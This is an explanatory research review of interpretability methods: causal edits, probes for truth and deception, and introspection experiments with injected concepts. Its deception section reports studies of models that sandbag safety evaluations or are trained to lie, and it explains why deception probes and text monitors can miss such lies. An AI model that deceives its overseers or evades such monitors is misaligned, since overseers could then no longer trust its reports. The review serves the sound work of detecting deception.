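Canby and colleagues call an edit complete if it fully changes the model's representation of the target property, and selective if it leaves its representations of other properties unchanged. They measured both with probes not used to make the edits. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output after the edit and the intended output. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in a probe's output for another property, as a fraction of the largest possible change. They combine completeness *C* and selectivity *S*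 into a reliability score, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is low if either is low.

The results for BERT's last layer show how hard it is to achieve both. The table lists three of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations across the boundaries that linear probes draw | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
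| FGSM | Uses a nonlinear probe's gradient to change its answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Stronger edits generally changed the target more thoroughly but disturbed the other property more. No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, while methods like FGSM were best in the first nine. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method achieved perfect completeness on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M and was more reliable than earlier methods on most tests. Selectivity is therefore the main remaining difficulty on those tests.

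Incomplete edits lead researchers to overestimate a direct route, while unselective edits lead them to underestimate it. In the original Dallas example, if an edit changed only two thirds of the model's information about the state, the score would fall from +6 to 0 instead of to −3. A researcher who subtracted this indirect effect of 6 from the total effect would estimate a direct effect of 6, twice its true size. If an edit instead changed the model's record of the city along with the state, the score would fall to −6, and the researcher would estimate no direct effect. Unselective edits are the bigger danger for the exclusive claim because they produce false evidence in its favour.

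An edit can also miss copies of the property. Canby and colleagues edited a single token position, but a transformer can keep the same information at other positions or restore it in later layers, as Othello-GPT restored its representation of the board after some early edits. Researchers can look for surviving copies by training new probes at every position and later layer, but this works only for copies in a form that the probes can read.

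### Edits that produce unnatural states

An edit can change exactly the right property and still create a state that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two-coordinate states that fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost state with the vertical coordinate of the topmost state gives a state *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate came from a normal state. They found that three common kinds of intervention also move language models' activations away from their usual distribution. They mention that Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the Dallas prompt, multiplied some features by up to 15.

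Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies a state *h* by a matrix *W*, and the unnatural part *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then the shift has no effect because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. The shift is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

To show how this can happen, Grant and colleagues hand-built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. They took the average difference between the two classes' states and added it to the states for class B. This made the network answer A, as intended, but for one of the inputs the new answer came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural member of both classes. The experiment would therefore have misled us about how the network usually recognises A.

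One precaution is to check how far edited states are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Google's Gemma 3. The edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, while the natural range was 0.90 to 1.11. The paper also found that restoring the activations at one token recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while restoring them one token later recovered none. General disruption wouldn't explain that difference.

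However, distance alone is not a good enough test. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) followed up on Grant and colleagues' work by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the benchmark prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which edits depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at picking out edits that had succeeded through a planted pathway. These edits tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

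Liu and Chen instead force each later neuron, after the edit, to stay within its usual range for the answer in question, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting the activations onto nearby natural ones first helped in some cases but not others.

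The results for unmodified models are mixed. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended noticeably on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, although this method was designed to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. Methods that search for an effective edit need particular care. When Liu and Chen trained one such method on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways.

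### Testing for a remaining direct route

The exclusive claim requires the state that carries the hidden property to be what Mueller calls a causal bottleneck, meaning that every causal path from the input to the output passes through it. Mueller sees no reason to expect this of single neurons, attention heads or features. Together, all the activations at the end of a layer form a bottleneck, but they almost always identify the exact input as well.

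One way to look for other paths is an interchange intervention, which exchanges part of the model's state between two inputs. Suppose that an invertible map *A* rearranges the activations so that the hidden property has its own coordinates, and that a matrix *D* selects them. The new state is

*h*′ = *A*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*A*(*h*₁) + *D* *A*(*h*₂)].

It takes the hidden property from the second input and everything else from the first, so a matching change in the output is evidence for the inclusive claim.

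Testing the exclusive claim also requires the opposite exchange, in which the property stays the same and everything else changes. In the Dallas example, putting California into the Dallas run gives −3, and replacing everything except Texas in the Dallas run with its counterpart from the Oakland run gives +3. If the input had no direct route to the output, the scores would be −6 and +6. If the opposite exchange changes the output, the cause might be a second copy of the property rather than a direct route. Researchers can separate these explanations by exchanging internal states between two inputs that have the same property, such as Dallas and Houston.

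Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies this idea to a complete explanation of a behaviour. Researchers specify which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. They then replace activations with those from randomly chosen inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and check whether the model performs as well as before. For example, if only the board mattered to Othello-GPT, activations from any other game with the same board and player to move should work equally well.

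Liu and Chen describe this resampling as a way to keep the test within the model's normal range. Each replacement activation does stay within that range, but activations from different inputs can still form an unnatural combination, as the disc example shows. Average performance can also stay the same if a direct route helps on some inputs and hurts on others, so individual predictions are worth comparing too.

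Researchers who look for circuits have a related test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish a faithful circuit, which can perform the task without the rest of the network, from a complete one, which includes all the important paths. (Completeness here is a property of a circuit, not of an edit.) Under a criterion due to Wang and colleagues, a circuit *C* is complete if it still behaves like the full network *G* whichever set of components *K* researchers remove from both. The incompleteness score is the distance between the outputs of *C* without *K* and *G* without *K*. A high score means that something outside the circuit can affect the behaviour, which contradicts the exclusive claim.

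There are too many possible sets *K* to test them all, so some researchers remove the whole circuit and check whether performance collapses, which is a much weaker test. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, and the correct name's lead fell by 4.75 points. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68 points.

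The difference comes from the heads outside the circuit, which added 1.44 points to the lead with the circuit in place but reduced the lead by 1.08 without the circuit. A researcher who saw only the fall of 4.75 might conclude that these heads contributed nothing to the normal behaviour.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained a small model on invented facts about people and questions such as who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of someone's instructor. To find out when the model used each person in the chain, they replaced its state at the last token with its state from another question. In one version, the other question had a different first intermediate person but the same people later in the chain.

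This replacement had a strong effect in the first layer and little effect in higher layers, where the first person evidently mattered almost entirely through the people who came next. Replacing states at earlier tokens had no effect, so a copy there probably wasn't contributing to the answer. This is good evidence that the first person didn't strongly affect the answer by another route. A weak effect could still exist. The model answered almost every question correctly, and the experiment measured changes in the probability of the right answer, so saturation could hide a small contribution.

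### Could the search have found a direct route?

Failing to find a direct route is weak evidence that none exists if the method would have missed one. Chen and colleagues show that the two standard ways of testing components can miss different kinds of components. One is to disrupt components in a normal run, which finds components that are all necessary but can miss them when any one is enough, as in the earlier example with components A and B. The other is to restore components in a disrupted run, which finds such alternatives but can miss components that work only together. Both methods find components whose effects simply add together.

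Most circuit searches use disruption and favour small circuits. If two routes are each sufficient, such a search can drop one without making the circuit less faithful. Using both disruption and restoration is a simple improvement.

Changing one component at a time has a more general limit. Suppose that component A feeds component B, so that B's value is normally *b* = *ma* + *c* when A's value is *a*, and let *a*₀ be A's value in the normal run. Consider an interaction of the form

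(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*).

Researchers who change only A or only B in each test would never detect this interaction, however many inputs they used. When they change only A, B follows the equation and the second bracket is zero. When they change only B, A stays at *a*₀ and the first bracket is zero.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much such experiments can miss when the connections are straight lines like this one and the possible explanations are cubic polynomials. Changing one component at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of this set of explanations untested when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. Real networks don't fit these assumptions exactly, and in 185 runs on three language models, changing one component at a time always revealed some trace of these interactions. But in 171 of those runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible,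 measured by mean square, when both components changed at once.

The most convincing check is to add a direct route of known strength and see whether the method finds it, much as Liu and Chen did with hidden pathways. For the question about capitals, researchers could copy the model and add a weak connection from the city name to the answer. If they can detect a route worth 1 point but not one worth half a point, finding nothing in the original model supports only the claim that any direct route is worth less than about 1 point. Even that limit could be too low, since an added route may be easier to find than one that training has spread across many components.

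The opposite error is also possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomised weights, because many methods produce plausible findings even there. If a method finds an equally strong "direct route" in a randomised network, its finding in the trained one is weak evidence. Measuring numerical noise, as Kadu and colleagues did, is also good practice. They had planned to compare their interactions with those for heads outside the circuit, but most of the interactions for those heads were too close to the noise, so they called the comparison unresolved.

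### What each conclusion needs

The exclusive claim is easier to establish for a particular range of inputs than for a model in general. In the middle of an Othello game, for instance, a network might depend only on the board, but use simpler rules near the end. Even within a fixed range, experiments can only limit how large the input's direct effect could be, so the conclusion should include that limit.

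| Conclusion | Evidence that it needs |
|---|---|
| The state carries the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs better than a strong baseline does. |
| The model tracks the property | Selective edits that keep the state within its normal range change the output as predicted, and similar edits to other parts of the state do not. |
| The property accounts for most of the input's effect on these inputs | The indirect effect is much larger than the direct effect in both directions, such as from Dallas to Oakland and back, and the interaction is small. |
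| The model tracks the property exclusively on these inputs, apart from effects below a stated size | The output changes by less than that size when researchers vary the cues and hold every copy of the property fixed, at weak values as well as strong ones. The same method detects a planted direct route of that size. |

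## How does the assumption affect claims that a model tracks truth, deception or its own states?

Researchers can vary an Othello board or the name of a city almost freely, but they have much less control over whether a statement is true, whether a model is deceiving someone, or what state the model is in. These are some of the hidden properties that people most want to read from a model's activations. Each leaves cues in the text, which could explain much of the evidence that models track these properties.

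### Truth

A truth probe learns from a model's activations for statements that people have labelled true or false. If it also works on new statements, the activations may represent whether a statement is true. But true statements also tend to be the ones that people write and believe, and representing what people write helps a model predict text, so the probe might be detecting what people tend to write rather than what is true.

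Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt some earlier truth probes on the language model LLaMA 30b. Probes on the last layer, trained on other topics, classified 83% of statements about science correctly. On negations of such statements (as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negations on another topic to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%. The probes had evidently found something that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

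They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. Its probe gives a probability *p*⁺ to a statement and *p*⁻ to its negation, and training minimises

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The probes satisfied both terms but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had learned which sentences contained a negation. Better data might fix that, but it wouldn't fix the method's logical problem, which is that consistency can't single out truth. The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its denial, "false or not commonly believed", also add up to one.

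Researchers can label only clear, uncontroversial statements as true or false, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed. A probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed would therefore pass the same tests as a probe for truth.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested one rival explanation, that the models represent how likely a text is rather than whether it is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the likely sentence is false. Truth and log probability correlated at −0.63 across the paper's negated statements about cities and at +0.85 across the plain versions. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes classified statements as true or false well where likely statements are usually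 true, but did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements are usually false. The models therefore contain information about truth that likelihood doesn't explain.

Common belief is harder to exclude, as some examples show.

| Statement | True? | Likely wording? | Commonly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | No |
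| Paris is not in Poland. | Yes | No | Yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | No | Yes | Yes |

Negated statements can distinguish truth from likelihood, but only popular errors, such as the one about brains, can distinguish truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't make the second distinction. If a probe classifies a popular error as true, it may be detecting common belief, or the model may represent truth but be wrong about brains. A good test would therefore need popular errors that the model demonstrably recognizes as errors.

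Marks and Tegmark also added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "true", where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated them like true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. This is good evidence that the model tracks something close to truth. However, a direction from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70 when added and 0.54 when subtracted, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why. Likelihood may contribute to the model's output, or the two directions may overlap. Neither explanation supports the claim that the model tracks truth and not likelihood.

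More recent probes generalise better in some ways and fail in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. There the probes' AUROC was about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

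A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists. But pushing the model's activations along that direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth helped. The general direction contains information about truth, but there is no good evidence that the model uses it to track truth.

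One of these failures may be less damaging than it looks. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labelled true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it tended to rank statements backwards. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned to recognise true statements and classify them as lies. The activations would then carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the user expects a falsehood.

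Truth probes also become less reliable on harder statements and after small changes in wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes generalise much less well when a task takes a few more steps. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites studies from 2025 which found that probes transferred poorly to new kinds of data and were sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. A typing error usually doesn't change whether a statement is true, so if it changes a probe's output, either the probe is also responding to the wording or the model has stopped tracking whether the statement is true.

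A model that predicts text must track what people commonly say, so the claim that it tracks truth and not popularity can't be true of the model as a whole. The claim could be true of one direction in the model's representations, if the value along that direction depended only on whether a statement was true, however popular the statement was. No experiment described here establishes that such a direction exists.

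The exclusion assumption doesn't matter for many purposes. A company that uses a probe to choose which answers a human should check needs only the inclusive claim and evidence that the probe works on similar answers. The exclusive claim is needed when someone wants to use the probe to settle a question on which common opinion may be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the eventual aim is to use probes on statements whose truth we don't know, and these are the cases where "true" and "widely believed" are most likely to differ.

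### Deception

Deceptive answers often come with text that signals deception, such as an instruction to lie or a discussion of fraud. A probe trained on such examples could respond to this wording, which any reader of the transcript can see, instead of or as well as the model's deception.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) trained linear probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic ones, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

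That 1% comes from chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest answers in conversations where deception is a topic. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a post about the work, the researchers suggest that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* mentions that the probe sometimes flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, which contain many of the words associated with deception.

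*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes tests of this weakness. The researchers asked models to be sarcastic, to give "wrong answers only", to speak as a medieval peasant, or to translate a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. In these cases the model is open about what it is doing or is only playing a part, but the probes often flagged its responses as deceptive. This is strong evidence that these probes respond to something besides an intention to deceive. It doesn't show that the models lack a representation of that intention, since a different probe might find it.

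Another approach is to compare probes with monitors that see only the text. Apollo Research gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether the other model had been deceptive. The best probe did about as well as GPT-4o, although the researchers had spent more effort on improving the probes. The text alone was therefore enough to reach that level of performance, but the probe and GPT-4o may have reached similar scores using different cues.

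The data-processing inequality also limits what a probe could add to a text monitor, since the activations of a model with fixed weights contain no information about deception that the complete text lacks. A probe can still outperform the monitor if the monitor has access to only part of the prompt, can't compute what the model computed, or lacks information that training stored in the weights, such as a false belief that only the suspect model holds.

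Many tests of lying don't create any of these conditions. In its *Aletheia Retrospective*, the research group EleutherAI reports that text monitoring "went much further than we expected" in its work on detecting deceptive models. A small judge model could use its own knowledge as a stand-in for what the monitored model knew. For example, a judge with basic knowledge of geography can flag the claim that Paris is in Poland without access to the other model's activations. EleutherAI found that probes worked fairly well within one scenario but picked up irrelevant signals outside it.

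Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on a harder case, 13 models trained to lie. Cooney checked in the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. The detectors were a judge that read the reasoning, a classifier based on token probabilities and two activation probes. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Part of its advantage came from Cooney's selection of models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning.

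The probes may have been relying on the instruction to lie, which would explain the drop. But trained lies may also look different inside a model from prompted ones, and later evidence suggests this is at least part of the explanation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that detecting different kinds of deception may require more flexible probes and more varied training data, and reports probes that were highly effective in Cooney's setting. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the probes rather than from missing information in the activations.

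*Telling FIBS* describes the wider evidence comparing probes with text monitors as mixed. For example, probes did at least as well as text monitors at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its response would be safe, but access to activations didn't help an automated auditor.

It is also hard to rely on a single probe because deception takes different forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that one universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact would have improved it by 0.108. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive by saying things that are misleading but not false. In those cases, even a perfect truth probe would have no falsehood to detect.

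The cleanest way to rule out wording as the explanation for a probe's score would be to hold the wording fixed. Researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs, have both produce the same sentence in reply to the same prompt, and check whether one probe can tell the lying copy from the honest one. If it can, the probe isn't relying on the text alone. To claim that the probe tracks only deception, researchers would also need to show that its score stays the same when the wording changes but the deception doesn't.

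A probe that passes neither test can still be useful alongside a text monitor, provided that it catches cases the monitor misses and someone reads the conversations it flags. Training a model to lower the probe's score is much riskier. If the state that the probe reads depends on both wording and deception, training could change the wording but leave the deception, making a low score misleading. Treating a low score as proof of honesty has the same problem. Both uses need the exclusive claim, and the second also needs a probe that covers every kind of deception.

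### A model's own states

A model's statement that it is unsure of an answer or has no hidden goal may be based on its internal state. The model may also have inferred it from the text, as an outside reader could.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment that seemed to show that a model can access its internal states. The original researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but a linear probe that saw only the input's token vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues instead grouped the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. In the original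 experiment, the model had probably learned to sort the sentences by meaning.

Planting a concept in the activations avoids this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for "bread". Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The concept is a planted property, so the prompt gives no clue to the right answer.

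The model could still learn the answer from its own words if the vector made it start writing about bread. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a false-report rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence.

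Lindsey also tested whether injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In another version of the experiment, the model could discuss any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing, so it didn't need to claim an injection to mention an injected concept such as bread. The success rate in that version was 18%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They also removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests, because they suspected that models learn in training to deny having thoughts.

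| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

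The "up to" figures are for the best layer. In Qwen, the best layer for noticing an injection was different from the best layer for naming the concept.

These models detect injections much more often than they correctly identify what was injected. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying it. Correct names seem to come mostly from the injected vector pushing the model towards that word as it writes.

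Some of the reports of injections are doubtful too. At one setting, Qwen under injection claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so part of the effect remains.

Macar and colleagues provide evidence that Gemma detects the injection through features just after the injected layer. These features respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise lead the model to answer no. In a different task, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed and varied where the injection occurred. The model had produced no earlier text from which it could infer the position. Together with Lindsey's results, this is strong evidence that some reports depend on the planted state.

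Models' reports of injected thoughts also depend on the prompt. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done reasonably well at Lindsey's task, often reported an injected thought there too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". So the reports track the injection, but not exclusively, because text alone can produce them. The models may have a single internal signal for "something is unusual" that either an injection or the prompt can activate.

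Singh and colleagues also object that a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would pass many of these tests, but few people would call it introspection. Lindsey likewise doesn't claim to have shown that the model represents its own state as a state.

In ordinary use, a model's state depends on the text, so an accurate report of that state could come from the state itself or from the text. The injection experiment is informative because it breaks this connection. Evidence about ordinary reports is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In work by Song and colleagues, however, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own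 probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Models also used hints planted in a prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their written explanations.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could predict its behaviour by running through the situation as it normally would, without examining any internal state.

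Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an ordinary self-report. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said that it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the word's concept into the activations *before* the word appeared, Claude more often said that it was intentional. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. Such judgements therefore depend partly on stored activations. The earlier finding that Gemma 3's stated confidence depends on its activations at a particular token supports the same conclusion. Neither result rules out that the text also contributes.

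A model's self-report can be useful even if it draws on the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A report that draws on both the text and the model's state could meet this definition.

The inclusive claim is therefore enough for using self-reports as leads. If a model reports that someone has tampered with its activations, its operators can check. It is not enough for an auditor who has read the transcript and wants to count the statement "I have no hidden goal" as independent evidence. Let *R* be the statement and *T* the transcript before it. If the model bases *R* only on *T*, then

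P(*R* | *T*, hidden goal) = P(*R* | *T*, no hidden goal),

and *R* should not change the auditor's mind at all. If the statement also depends on the model's state, it can be worth something, but treating it as fully independent of the transcript would require the exclusive claim. Injection experiments don't measure how much it is worth, because the experimenter chooses how strongly to inject the concept. A model with a hidden goal might also lie about it, however good its access to its own state.
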